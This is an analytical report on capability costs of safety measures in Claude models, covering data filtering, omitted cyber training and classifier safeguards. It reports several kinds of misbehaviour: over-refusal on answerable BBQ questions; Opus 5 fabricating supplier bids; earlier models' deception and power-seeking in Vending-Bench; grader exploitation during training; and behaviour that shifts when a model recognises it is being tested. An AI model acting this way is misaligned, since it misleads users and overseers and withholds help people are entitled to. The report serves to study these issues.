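| BBQ, questions with a stated answer | 81.3% | 72.1% |

*Claude Opus 4.8*, a review of the release by the blogger Zvi, places the model about midway between Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview in capability. This suggests that the loss of business skill was narrow. Opus 4.8 also improved by more than half on AutomationBench, another business simulation, but its tasks consist of updating records and following company policies amid planted distractions, not bargaining with suppliers. Gains from other work could still hide a broader loss.

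Opus 4.8 shows a loss of capability on BBQ, a test of social bias, that neither general progress nor the removed training component obviously explains. On questions where the passage contained enough information for an answer, the model replied about 27% of the time that the answer could not be determined. These replies made up about 97% of its errors on those questions. Anthropic calls this over-refusal because the errors did not favor stereotypes. Training that rewards a model for admitting uncertainty could cause this, as could training against biased answers, but Anthropic identifies neither as the cause.

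### Whether the tests measure alignment

The evidence for the benefit side of this trade comes from tests of conduct, and critics have questioned the tests' construct validity, or how well they measure what they are supposed to. The critics say some of the card's reassurance goes further than the evidence supports, though they credit Anthropic with unusual openness and don't argue that Opus 4.8 is unsafe.

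Their first objection concerns models that recognize tests. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, found that Opus 4.8 could tell records of real use from synthetic copies of the same tasks with 79% accuracy, up from 68% for Opus 4.7. When Anthropic suppressed the internal signals that accompany this recognition, the model became somewhat more deceptive and more willing to help with misuse. Some of the measured honesty may depend on the model recognizing that it is in a test.

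Andon Labs reports that Opus 4.8 often recognized that Vending-Bench was a simulation, which could make its behavior better or worse. Misconduct can be easier to justify when no real person suffers. But the model sometimes declined to fix prices because it expected the simulation to punish it, whereas the older Claude Sonnet 4.5 had refused on ethical grounds. A model that behaves well only to avoid a penalty may behave worse where it expects none, so fewer violations in the simulation are weak evidence of how it would run a real business.

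Critics also doubt that Anthropic can see enough of the model's motives in its written reasoning. In about 0.1% of the training episodes that Anthropic reviewed, Opus 4.8's written reasoning included explicit speculation about how to satisfy a grader in ways that departed from the task. Preliminary readings of the model's internal activity suggested some awareness of graders in about 5% of sampled episodes and attempts to exploit them in about 0.5%. The two methods measure different things, and Anthropic considers some of the internal cases harmless, but some of the behavior probably doesn't appear in written reasoning.

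The last objection is that Anthropic relied heavily on its own models as judges. Opus 4.7 summarized Opus 4.8's training records and scored how well the new model followed Anthropic's written principles. Models that share training may share blind spots, which would make their agreement weaker evidence. To partly address this, the nonprofit Meridian Labs and the UK institute ran a smaller public version of the behavioral tests with judge models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Opus 4.8 scored best among publicly available models on nearly every measure.

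These objections weaken the case for a large general improvement in honesty more than the case for a change in business conduct, which Andon Labs observed in detail. They hardly affect the measured capability losses, because a model that suspects a test has no obvious reason to lose money to scammers.

### The later models' profits and conduct

When Anthropic published the card, it was working on training that would restore the business skills without the misconduct. The behavior of the next models suggests this is difficult. In June 2026, Andon Labs' *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench* described Claude Fable 5 as a step back toward the deceptive and power-seeking conduct of the models before Opus 4.8. Fable 5 also did best at the High setting rather than Max, according to a correction in Anthropic's card, so Opus 4.8 was not the only model that didn't benefit from the longest reasoning.

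TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 5 then earned a record average of $11,182 in a competitive version of the simulation. Opus 5 fabricated bids from suppliers while doing so. The figure isn't directly comparable with the earlier balances because competitors change the market. Profit and dishonesty returned together, but this doesn't establish that Anthropic had restored the old training or that the lies produced the profit.

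Resistance to prompt injection seems to have recovered more cleanly. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5, which has the same weights as Fable 5, scored between Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview for resistance in coding and computer use, and had the best result so far on Gray Swan's external benchmark. In July, Anthropic's Boris Cherny called Opus 5 "our least prompt injectable model yet" (quoted in Willison, 2026). Opus 5's training had a different safety-motivated gap, because Anthropic avoided teaching it some cyber skills.

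## Filtered pretraining data and Claude Opus 5: leaving dangerous skills out of training

Developers sometimes leave dangerous material out of training to make a model worse at a particular skill. A model that never learned how to make a biological weapon can't be tricked into explaining it. The alignment tax is whatever the model loses in other subjects, such as ordinary biology or programming. Researchers have measured both the intended loss and the alignment tax by training small models from scratch with and without the dangerous text. Anthropic took a related approach with Claude Opus 5 by choosing not to train it on cybersecurity tasks, but it published no version with that training for comparison.

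### Intended and unintended loss

Most tests of dangerous knowledge are multiple-choice, and a model that knows nothing still gets a quarter of four-option questions right by guessing. A fall from 40% to 30% on such a test is therefore larger than it looks. It helps to express the loss as a share of the score above chance:

share lost = (U − F) / (U − c)

U is the unfiltered model's score, F is the filtered model's score and c is the score from guessing. In the example, the share lost is 10/15, or two thirds. A developer wants a share near 1 on the dangerous subject (the intended loss) and near 0 on everything else (the unintended loss).

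### Biology text removed from 6.9-billion-parameter models

The most detailed public experiment is *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025), from EleutherAI, a nonprofit research group, with the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford. The researchers trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters that differed only in what had been filtered out of their training data. Each model learned from 550 billion tokens, which are short pieces of text, and the last 50 billion came from a smaller collection that included many scientific papers.

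The filter has two steps:

1. A program searches each document for terms on a blocklist, such as "pathogen", and keeps any document with fewer than two of them.
2. A small classifier reads the remaining documents and removes those it judges to contain knowledge related to biological threats.

The strict version skips the classifier and removes every document the blocklist catches, which was 8.42% of documents in the main stage and 9.36% in the last stage. Another model had the strict filter in the main stage and both the blocklist and the classifier in the last stage, where they removed 4.96%. The classifier therefore cleared nearly half of the documents the blocklist caught in that stage. The researchers replaced the removed documents with ones that the blocklist had caught but the classifier had cleared, which kept the amount of science in the data about the same. All the filtered models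 saw some text more than once, so that they trained on as many tokens as the unfiltered one. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

WMDP-Bio, the test of the targeted knowledge, asks about subjects close to biological weapons without being dangerous itself. Choosing the longest answer every time scores 46% on the original version. The researchers therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and they also ran a version in which the model never sees the options side by side. EleutherAI's *deep-ignorance-unfiltered*, the page from which anyone can download the model, gives these scores:

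| Test (% correct) | Unfiltered | Strict filter throughout | Strict filter, then both steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| WMDP-Bio, options shown | 43.0 | 35.4 | 34.0 |
| WMDP-Bio, options not shown together | 36.3 | 24.4 | 26.8 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 44.9 | 43.2 | 44.8 |
| PIQA (everyday physical reasoning) | 76.4 | 75.7 | 76.9 |
| LAMBADA (last word of a passage) | 47.1 | 47.3 | 54.1 |
| HellaSwag (plausible continuations) | 55.8 | 55.9 | 55.8 |

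As intended, the strict filter removed 67% of the above-chance score on WMDP-Bio, and the milder combination removed 63%, both averaged over the benchmark's two versions.

O'Brien and colleagues report no observed degradation of unrelated capabilities. That fairly describes the milder combination, but the strictly filtered model scored 1.7 points lower on MMLU, or 9% of its score above chance. MMLU has about 14,000 questions, so the difference is nearly three standard errors. Worse performance on biology alone can't easily explain the drop. Only four of the 57 subjects are biological, and if all subjects were weighted equally, the average score on those four would have had to fall by 24 points to produce the whole loss.

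The drop in MMLU scores may instead be due to chance in training. EleutherAI lists five filtered models that went through both stages with no other safety method, and all five scored below the unfiltered one on MMLU. Even if filtering made no difference, the unfiltered model would score highest of the six about one time in six, so chance could account for this result. The differences among the five filtered models are more suggestive. The two with the strict filter in the last stage lost about 1.7 points each, while the other three lost between 0.1 and 1.0, as one would expect if discarding harmless science lowered the scores.

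The general average can also mislead by suggesting that filtering improves general ability. With the milder combination, the average of the four general tests rose by 1.8 points, but nearly all of this came from a seven-point gain on LAMBADA. The unfiltered model's LAMBADA score fell from 63% to 47% during the last stage of training. Since the score can change by 16 points for reasons unrelated to filtering, the seven-point gain is poor evidence that filtering helps.

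### How well the intended loss lasts

O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, a post-training method that scrambles a model's internal activity on harmful subjects. On the unfiltered model, circuit breaking reduced WMDP-Bio scores by about as much as filtering did, though the basic version also lowered the HellaSwag score by five points. The effect of circuit breaking disappeared quickly when the researchers trained the model further on harmless encyclopedia articles. The filtered models did not recover the missing knowledge from those articles, and they resisted 10,000 steps of training on 305 million tokens of the material the filter was meant to remove.

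The filtered models had no such resistance to information in the prompt, and did well when a passage containing the answer came with the question. Filtering had removed facts but not the ability to understand text about the subject, so a model with a search tool could recover some of those facts.

A filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt, which weakens filtering as a safeguard but also reduces the capability that users lose. A biologist can paste in a paper and ask about it, and O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a company could give trusted users a model connected to a database of the missing material. Tests that don't supply documents would then overstate what those users lose.

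### Anthropic's filtered and unfiltered pairs

Anthropic's own experiment covered chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, used a small language model to score every pretraining document for harmfulness, removed the documents above a threshold and trained pairs of models from scratch. They drew the filtered data from a larger pool, so both models in a pair saw the same number of documents.

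Accuracy on WMDP questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8% after filtering. Anthropic calls this a 33% reduction because the unfiltered model beat guessing by 8.7 points, and the filtered model lost 2.9 of those points. By the same formula, the strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed twice as large a share of above-chance accuracy, though the two experiments used different questions. The 33% figure is uncertain because the scores are so close to chance. If the published margins of 0.4 points are standard errors, the true reduction could be from about 22% to 44%.

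Filtering caused no significant drop on harmless tests of general knowledge, chemistry and biology, prose, code and mathematics, but this result is for one threshold, which the researchers selected after trying several. Filtering hurt mathematics scores at some thresholds and helped at others, which looks like noise, and picking a threshold from noisy results tends to make it look a little better than it is. When the filter was too aggressive, it mainly hurt performance on ordinary chemistry and biology.

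Anthropic does not give the exact size of these medium-sized models or the share of data it removed. The unfiltered model also knew very little about the dangerous subject. A large commercial model knows far more about weapons and related harmless science, so filtering could remove more of both kinds of knowledge.

### The dispute over dual-use science

The main disagreement about filtering is whether the unintended loss of capability would stay low in a large model. Skeptics argue that removing only documents about weapons does little to a capable model, because it can work out much of what is missing from general science or look it up. They say that removing enough to make the model unhelpful for weapons work would take out so much biology and chemistry that scientists would lose a useful tool.

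Supporters reply that the loss depends on how carefully the developer filters. Replacing the removed documents with general biology text, as O'Brien and colleagues did, seems to prevent much of the damage. A developer could also release a filtered model to the public and give registered scientists a copy trained further on the removed text. The unintended loss would then mainly affect people who need the knowledge but haven't registered.

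More precise filters would help too. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) reports that removing individual tokens instead of whole documents reduces the unwanted skill by the same amount with less damage to wanted ones. The method also became more effective as the models got larger. At 1.8 billion parameters, it made learning the unwanted subject thousands of times less efficient. This is some evidence against the claim that larger models will infer what was filtered out, but models with 1.8 billion parameters are very small and can't search the web and reason at length about what they find.

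Anthropic concedes part of the skeptics' argument. In a post about GRAM, an experimental alternative to filtering that it has not applied to any Claude model, Anthropic writes that some dual-use skills may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate cleanly. If so, some unintended loss would remain even with better filters. The published experiments can't measure that minimum loss, because multiple-choice exams test whether a model recognizes facts about viruses, not whether it can help run a virology project.

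### Documents about well-behaved AI

A developer can also change a model's behavior by adding pretraining text. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, suspected that models learn to misbehave partly from training on text about AI systems that misbehave. They had language models write millions of documents in which an AI faces a tempting choice, such as deceiving its developers to avoid being shut down, and does the right thing. These documents made up about 1% of the training data for a new 6.9-billion-parameter model. The baseline started from the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model.

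The share of misaligned choices fell from 45% to 9% on questions that offered one aligned and one misaligned action, and from 40% to 6% on questions for which the researchers had written no matching documents. Much of the benefit remained after both models went through the same post-training.

No capability was supposed to fall, so every lost point here is unintended. Tice and colleagues call the effect on general capabilities "marginal" and put the loss at two to four points on average. The table shows scores after post-training, in percent:

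| Test | No added documents | Added throughout | Added at the very end |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (exam questions) | 53 | 51 | 47 |
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 85 | 74 | 83 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 35 | 30 | 36 |
| PIQA (physical reasoning) | 66 | 55 | 63 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 62 | 62 | 61 |
| PopQA (factual recall) | 11 | 10 | 10 |
| CUTE (spelling and characters) | 33 | 31 | 32 |
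| Average | 49 | 45 | 47 |

Adding documents throughout lowers the average by about 4.6 points when calculated from the individual scores, slightly more than the difference between the rounded averages. Two individual scores fell much further, by 11 points each. One was PIQA, which has only two options per question, so its fall from 66% to 55% removes about two thirds of the score above chance, a loss that few people who need physical reasoning would call marginal.

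Part of the fall on PIQA may reflect how the model answers rather than what it knows. The pretrained model behind the baseline had scored 79% on PIQA in EleutherAI's tests, so the later training or the test set-up had already lowered the baseline's score. Some of the differences may also be due to chance, because Tice and colleagues lacked the resources to repeat the training and shuffled the data differently for the model that saw the documents throughout.

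Adding the documents only in the last 1% of training avoided most of the large losses and kept most of the benefit. But this version still lost six points on MMLU, which the paper describes as largely unaffected. The researchers also tried filtering out text about AI instead, which removed 9.3% of the pretraining documents. This lowered the average score by only about one point, but it reduced the share of misaligned choices before post-training only to 31%. The more effective method had the higher alignment tax, at least in this single set of runs.

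### Filtering and selective reduction in commercial models

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues found that several large developers had mentioned filtering harmful pretraining data, but none had given precise details of what they removed, how much, by what method or with what result. For example, an OpenAI report on an open-weights model, quoted in Fortune's *Worried AI could teach people to build bioweapons* (2025), mentions filtering "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge". Stella Biderman, who worked on *Deep Ignorance*, told Fortune that companies keep pretraining secret because of competition and concern over copyright.

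Anthropic was similarly brief about Claude Opus 4.7. It had just restricted access to Claude Mythos Preview because of that model's cyber skills, and wanted Opus 4.7 to be less capable in this one area. According to ITPro, Anthropic wrote that during training it "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities". It is unclear from this wording what Anthropic tried, whether it worked or whether the released model includes it.

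The scores are consistent with some success in reducing cyber skills. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 makes a big leap in coding* describes a clear improvement in programming over Opus 4.6, while Zvi's *Opus 4.7 Part 1* puts the two models' cyber skills at a similar level. Breaking software requires understanding it, so one might have expected both to improve. Cyber skills could also have stayed flat because the new training happened to cover other things. Only a comparison with a second Opus 4.7, trained without the attempted reduction, could separate these explanations or show whether programming would have improved even more.

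### Claude Opus 5's cyber scores

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026. It writes in the system card that it "did not deliberately train" the model on cybersecurity tasks, and it attributes any cyber skill to general improvement. This is a narrower step than filtering, because Anthropic doesn't claim to have removed writing about security from the pretraining data. That data may still include a great deal about the subject.

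Anthropic's OSS-Fuzz test covers about 830 entry points into widely used open-source programs. The model has to find a flaw without hints and then turn it into an attack. It gets partial credit for crashing the program and full credit for taking control of it. In another test, the model receives known crashes in Firefox 147 and has to build a working exploit from one of them. ExploitBench uses 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, and CyScenarioBench simulates multi-stage attacks. Anthropic turned off the classifiers that block cyber requests, so the scores reflect the models themselves.

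| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: found a vulnerability | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: at least partial progress | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| Firefox: complete exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

Opus 5 finds flaws almost as often as Mythos 5 but is much less likely to turn them into working attacks. The OSS-Fuzz result, which the press featured, is the weakest evidence for this, because a split as uneven as 4 to 13 would occur about 5% of the time even if the two models were equally good at exploits. The Firefox result is much stronger evidence. Opus 5 succeeded in 131 of 250 attempts, and Mythos 5 succeeded in 221 of 250.

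The UK AI Security Institute found no such gap in its own tests of simulated attacks on whole networks. An early version of Opus 5 completed an attack on a simulated company network in eight of ten attempts, and the institute judged it about as capable as Mythos 5 against small, weakly defended networks. These attacks rely on outdated software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so they may require less of the exploit-writing skill that Opus 5 lacks.

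### Why the gap with Mythos 5 is not the effect of the omission

SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic frames the weaker exploit scores as a deliberate outcome. That may be right, but Mythos 5 is not just Opus 5 with cyber training added. As with the business training missing from Opus 4.8, the gap reflects both the omitted training and every other difference between the two models. The gap on complete Firefox exploits is 36 points. The omission accounts for about 18 of them if Opus 5 would have scored 70% with cyber training, and for none if the training would not have raised its score. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* lists Opus 5's size, architecture, training data and methods as undisclosed, so outsiders can't estimate the other differences from the design. The card's chapter on cyber skills also doesn't describe how Anthropic trained Mythos 5 in this area.

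Tests in other fields allow a rough comparison of the models' general ability. On six research-engineering tasks, such as speeding up the training of a language model, Opus 5 beat Mythos 5 on three and lost on three. If the models are about equally good engineers, general ability is unlikely to explain a 36-point difference in exploits, and the omission from training becomes a more plausible cause. This argument assumes that skill at writing exploits normally rises with other engineering skills, which may not hold for two models whose training could differ in many other ways.

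Opus 5's success rate on Firefox exploits was six times that of its predecessor, Opus 4.8. Anthropic's decision to leave out cyber training may well have slowed the growth of this dangerous skill, but general training still raised it substantially. Measuring the intended loss would require comparing Opus 5 with a version that had cyber training, and Anthropic has reported no such model.

### The effect on ordinary programming

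Neither the card's summary nor its chapter on cyber skills estimates how the omission affected everyday programming. The summary lists agentic coding among the areas where Opus 5 improved most over Opus 4.8, and that gain could easily hide a small loss from the omission.

There is reason to expect some loss, because writing an exploit gives practice in reading unfamiliar code, tracking how a program uses memory and testing guesses about why it crashed. Those skills also help in repairing software, especially in languages such as C. A model without this practice might be slightly worse at hard debugging, and perhaps at noticing when its own code is unsafe. However, the near-equal scores for finding flaws are evidence against a large loss in the ability to notice unsafe code.

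Leaving out cyber training could also have made Opus 5 better at everyday programming, if Anthropic used the training time it saved on other programming tasks. The alignment tax on coding would then be negative.

Anthropic could estimate how leaving out cyber training affected Opus 5's coding ability without repeating the whole of training. It could train one copy of the model further on cyber tasks and another for just as long on ordinary tasks, then give both the same coding tests. The result would be approximate because the order of training would differ from a normal release. The experiment would also create a model with the skills Anthropic was trying to avoid, and Anthropic would have to keep that model secure or delete it.

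## Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1: one model scored with stricter and looser safeguards

Anthropic added the main safeguards on Claude Fable 5.1 after training, so it could measure how much they reduce capability by testing the same model with and without them. It has no such test for the cyber training that Claude Opus 5 lacks. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 with identical weights. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of technical work at the command line, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1, which has the stricter safeguards, scored 55.8%. Because the weights are identical, differences in training cannot explain the 5.1-point gap.

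### How the safeguards change an answer

Fable's safeguards rely on classifiers, which Anthropic describes as separate AI systems that detect possible misuse and prevent the main model from responding. They cover cybersecurity, biology, chemistry and distillation (training a competing model on Claude's answers). When Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the first model of this kind, in June 2026, its apps handled requests as follows:

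1. The classifiers check for the restricted subjects.
2. If they flag nothing, Fable answers, using the same weights as Mythos.
3. If they flag something, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, and the app tells the user.

Since Fable 5.1, Opus 5 has handled blocked biology tasks, while Opus 4.8 still handles blocked cyber tasks. Companies that connect their own software to Fable get no automatic fallback by default, according to Anthropic, so a blocked request may get no answer.

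If the classifiers intervene in a share f of the attempts at a benchmark, then

cost of the safeguards = f × (m − a)

Here m is the share of those attempts that the model would have completed without safeguards, and a is the share that succeed after the intervention. If the tester counts every blocked attempt as a failure, a is 0. If another model takes over, a is that model's success rate on those attempts.

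Safeguards can even raise a model's score. On the BioMysteryBench problems that human experts did not solve, Anthropic reports 51.8% for Opus 5 and 44.1% for Mythos 5.1. If Fable 5.1's safeguards had sent all of these problems to Opus 5, Fable 5.1 would have scored nearly eight points higher than Mythos 5.1.

Because the formula compares scores from the same weights, it doesn't measure any capability lost to safety training. Mythos 5.1 went through the same safety training as Fable 5.1 and refuses malicious coding requests about as often as other recent Claude models.

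### The standard error on 66 tasks

Terminal-Bench 4.0 has 66 tasks in fields such as computational biology, physics simulation and computer-aided design. Anthropic ran each task ten times with Mythos 5.1 and fifteen times with Fable 5.1, and reports a standard error of 1.6 to 2 points for each model. If both errors are 2 points, the standard error of the difference is √(2² + 2²), or about 2.8 points, and the 95% confidence interval for the difference is 5.1 ± 5.5 points. That interval includes zero, so the two scores alone don't rule out chance.

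The result is so close that rounding matters. Anthropic doesn't give its formula, but treating every attempt as an independent question reproduces the published range:

Mythos 5.1: √(0.609 × 0.391 / 660) ≈ 1.9 points

Fable 5.1: √(0.558 × 0.442 / 990) ≈ 1.6 points

With these values the interval is 5.1 ± 4.8, which just excludes zero.

However, ten attempts at one task reveal less about a model than single attempts at ten tasks. For n tasks with k attempts each, the standard error is

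SE = √( [V + (p(1 − p) − V)/k] / n )

where p is the average score and V is the variance of the model's true success rate from task to task. If all the tasks are equally hard for the model, V is 0 and the formula gives the 1.9 points above. If the model always solves some tasks and never solves the others, the error for Mythos 5.1 rises to 6.0 points, because the repeated attempts add no information.

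Anthropic took this into account on a related 70-task test, Terminal-Bench-Science, where it reports errors of 3.5 to 4.5 points from about as many attempts as on Terminal-Bench 4.0. It explains that a given model solves two thirds of the tasks either at least 80% or at most 20% of the time, so most of the uncertainty comes from the choice of tasks. Solve rates on Terminal-Bench 4.0 may be less extreme, but its tasks are very unlikely to be equally hard, so its published errors probably leave this uncertainty out.

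Both products attempted the same 66 tasks, so variation between attempts is the only chance error that matters when measuring the safeguards' effect on those tasks. The published errors are if anything too large for this purpose, and the gap is probably real, though it doesn't exceed the chance error by a wide margin.

A company that wants to know how much the safeguards would lower scores on other tasks of this kind needs to use the larger error. If each score had an error of 4 points, the difference would be 5.1 ± 11 points when the scores are treated as independent. Comparing the results task by task would narrow this to about 5.1 ± 3.5 if they had a correlation of 0.9, which is plausible because the weights are identical. Anthropic published only the averages, so readers can't make that comparison.

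### Interventions as evidence of the cause

Because Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, the possible causes of the gap in their scores are the safeguards, chance and small differences in the test set-up. The last two can have a sizable effect. Anthropic measured Fable 5 at 42.0% on Terminal-Bench 4.0, while the benchmark's public leaderboard lists it at 44.5%.

In a footnote to its June system card, Anthropic attributes Fable 5's slightly lower scores on certain tests to the model's safeguards, including the fallback to Opus 4.8. In the September card, under the results for OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, Anthropic says that interventions likely reduce Fable's scores. In the section on Terminal-Bench 4.0, it doesn't explain the 5.1-point difference or say how many interventions there were.

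That number would be a strong check on the explanation. Since m − a can't exceed 1, safeguards that intervene in 2% of attempts can lower the expected score by at most two points. To account for the whole gap, they would have had to intervene in at least 5.1% of Fable 5.1's attempts, or about 50 of 990.

The true number would probably have to be much higher. Opus 5 scored 52.3% on the same test, only 8.6 points below Mythos 5.1. If the blocked tasks were typical and Opus 5 took over all of them, the safeguards would have to intervene in 59% of attempts to produce the 5.1-point gap (5.1/8.6). A lower rate could explain the gap if Opus 4.8 took over many of the tasks and did worse than Opus 5, or if Mythos 5.1 had an unusually large lead on the blocked tasks.

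For the June models, Anthropic published a count on an earlier version of the test. Its summary table has separate scores for both products on four benchmarks:

| Test | Mythos 5 | Fable 5 | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software repair) | 95.5% | 95% | 0.5 |
| SWE-bench Pro (harder software repair) | 80.3% | 80% | 0.3 |
| OSWorld-Verified (computer use) | 85.0% | 85.0% | 0 |
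| Terminal-Bench 2.1 (command-line work) | 88.0% | 84.3% | 3.7 |

On Terminal-Bench 2.1, the safeguards interrupted 20.9% of Fable 5's attempts, and Opus 4.8 finished those attempts. This is much better evidence for the attribution than the 3.7-point difference alone, which has an uncertainty of about ±4.5 points if both products made the same number of attempts. The near-equal scores on software repair are also consistent with the attribution, because ordinary bug fixes are less likely to trigger a cyber classifier.

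The 3.7-point loss is larger than Opus 4.8's overall score would predict. Opus 4.8 scored 82.7% when it did the whole test itself, 5.3 points below Mythos 5. If the interrupted tasks were typical, the fallback should have lowered the score by 0.209 × 5.3, or about 1.1 points. A loss of 3.7 points means that the success rate on the interrupted attempts fell by about 18 points. Opus 4.8 may be especially weak on the tasks that trigger the classifiers, or it may do worse when it continues another model's unfinished work. The difference between 1.1 and 3.7 points could also be due to chance.

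A developer could settle whether the safeguards cause the gap by separating the attempts in which a classifier intervened from those in which none did. Fable should do as well as Mythos on the same tasks when no classifier intervened. If it does, the safeguards must account for any remaining gap.

### Zeros, fallback answers and missing scores

Testers have handled blocked tasks in at least four ways, sometimes within one system card:

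| Test and model | What happened to a blocked task | Reported interventions |
|---|---|---|
| OSWorld 2.0, Fable 5.1 | Scored as zero | Not given |
| AutomationBench, Fable 5 | Scored as zero | Not given |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0, Fable 5.1 | Opus 4.8 or Opus 5 took over | Not given |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, Fable 5 | Opus 4.8 took over | 20.9% of attempts |
| Toolathlon, Fable 5.1 | Opus 4.8 took over, or the attempt ended and counted as a failure | 11 and 4 of 324 attempts |
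| ProgramBench, Fable 5 | Anthropic published no score | Not given |
| OpenAI's November comparison, Fable 5.2 | OpenAI left the task out | 9 of 122 tasks |

Cyber tests show how much the handling of blocked requests can affect a score. For its launch announcement, Anthropic ran Fable 5 in a mode that blocks requests without passing them on, and the model made no progress on the tasks. With the fallback on, Anthropic reports, Fable 5 performs about as well as Opus 4.8. Neither result reflects the ability of the weights, since Mythos 5, which shares them, wrote working exploits in 88.4% of its attempts on the Firefox test. The safeguards are meant to reduce performance on cyber tasks, but the loss is unintended when the same kind of block occurs on a harmless physics or office task.

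Handling blocked tasks differently for two models can also look like progress. On AutomationBench, Fable 5 scored 17.05% and Fable 5.1 scored 31.4%. Fable 5 got a zero whenever its safeguards intervened, while another model completed any blocked tasks for Fable 5.1. Some of the 14-point gain may therefore come from the scoring, but it is impossible to tell how much without knowing how many zeros Fable 5 got.

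Toolathlon is easier to interpret because Anthropic counted the interventions. Fable 5.1 completed 252 of 324 attempts, or 77.8%, while Mythos 5, tested without classifiers, had scored 79.3%. The safeguards affected 15 of Fable 5.1's attempts, and a fallback model took over in 11 of them. If the fallback model failed all 11 and Fable 5.1 would have completed all 15 by itself, its score without safeguards would have been 82.4%. If the fallback model completed all 11 and Fable 5.1 would have failed all 15, the score would have been 74.4%. Mythos 5's score lies inside this range, so the figures don't show that the newer weights are worse at these tasks.

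ProgramBench tests whether a model can rebuild a program from its compiled form and documentation. The June card gives no separate ProgramBench result for Fable 5 because, Anthropic explains, the central task belongs to a category that the cyber classifiers block. Omitting the score is reasonable if the goal is to describe the weights, but the results then don't show that a customer who does this kind of work loses most of what the model offers.

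By September, Anthropic was running the benchmark with Fable 5.1's classifiers on. In its tests comparing multi-agent set-ups with a single agent, the fallback model, Opus 5, completed at least one turn in 72% of runs but under 1% of all turns. If each turn had an independent 0.5% chance of being blocked, a run of about 250 turns would contain at least one block 72% of the time. The share of runs with a block is therefore a poor measure of how much work the fallback model did. Anthropic advises using the scores from these tests only to compare the set-ups with each other.

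When OpenAI compared Fable 5.2 with its own models in November 2026, it scored Fable 5.2 on only 113 of the 122 tasks. A model that solves 60% of those 113 tasks would score 55.6% on the full set if the nine excluded tasks counted as failures, and 63.0% if it could have solved them all. Excluding the tasks is fair to a developer whose model is capable but restricted, as long as the competing models are scored on the same 113. But it overstates the performance a customer gets if their work includes the nine excluded tasks.

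Independent testers of Fable 5 also had to choose how to score blocked questions. According to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, the model ranked highest on questions it answered without a fallback, and at or near the top when Opus 4.8 answered the blocked questions. Its rank dropped significantly when testers scored refusals as failures or measured the two models separately. It refused 9% of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, so the way testers scored refusals could by itself change the result by up to nine percentage points.

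Which of these treatments is right depends on the reader. Fallback scores describe the service people get in Anthropic's apps, although they credit Fable with another model's answers. Scoring blocked requests as zeros is closer to what a company experiences if it has not turned the fallback on. The Mythos score is the best measure of the weights, but most customers can't buy Mythos.

### Fewer blocks from the same kind of classifier

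The amount of capability lost to these safeguards can change even if the model doesn't. At the June launch, Anthropic wrote that it had tuned the classifiers cautiously so it could release Fable 5 quickly, and that most biology and chemistry requests would go to Opus 4.8. Its early data showed no fallback in more than 95% of sessions. The 20.9% fallback rate on Terminal-Bench 2.1 is therefore much higher than a typical user would see, though a biologist or security engineer might see more fallbacks.

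After a report of a way around the safeguards, Anthropic trained a new classifier to block the reported behavior. Fable 5's weights stayed the same, but results from June may not describe the product customers used afterwards. Anthropic also acknowledged blocking some tasks that were unlikely to be dangerous.

The restrictions became looser with Fable 5.1. Axios' *Anthropic releases new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026) reports 85% fewer interventions on medical and biology questions, and roughly 60% fewer cyber interventions per session for some users. Cyber blocks may have fallen partly because Anthropic now allows Fable 5.1 to search source code for vulnerabilities. Anthropic also says the classifiers flag fewer requests by mistake than Fable 5's did at launch, though they still trigger more often than those on Opus 5. It kept a wider safety margin because Fable 5.1 has stronger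 cyber skills. The nine tasks that OpenAI left out show that blocks were still affecting test results by the time of Fable 5.2.

These changes complicate comparisons between releases. If Fable 5.1 scores higher than Fable 5, the weights may be better, the classifiers may have intervened less, or both. Only the Mythos scores separate the two effects, and the September summary table lists a separate Mythos 5.1 score only for Terminal-Bench 4.0.

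Safeguards can also lead customers to use Claude less. Joseph Perla, whose company routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users wanted to rely less on Claude partly because of the interventions. A user who loses one answer in a long project may switch models for the whole project, and an average score over tasks would not capture that loss.

### Why training has no such switch

A classifier is a separate program, so Anthropic can remove it and run the test again on the same weights. Safety training changes the weights themselves, which also hold the model's knowledge of mathematics, programming and everything else. A developer can't take out a separate part to recover the model as it would have been without that training.

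A developer that has left material out of training has nothing to remove from the model. It would have to teach the model the missing skill, and the result would depend on how well the teaching worked.

A constraint in the weights also leaves no record of when it acted. Evaluators can count a classifier's interventions, and that count sets an upper limit on the points the classifier could have taken off the score. But when a model trained without cyber tasks fails to debug a program, the failure looks the same whether the missing practice caused it or the problem was too hard. Refusals are an exception because they are visible in the answer, but lost knowledge and excess caution often are not.

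Developers still have a good reason to build constraints into the weights, because an attacker who gets past Fable's classifiers has access to a model with all of Mythos's skills.

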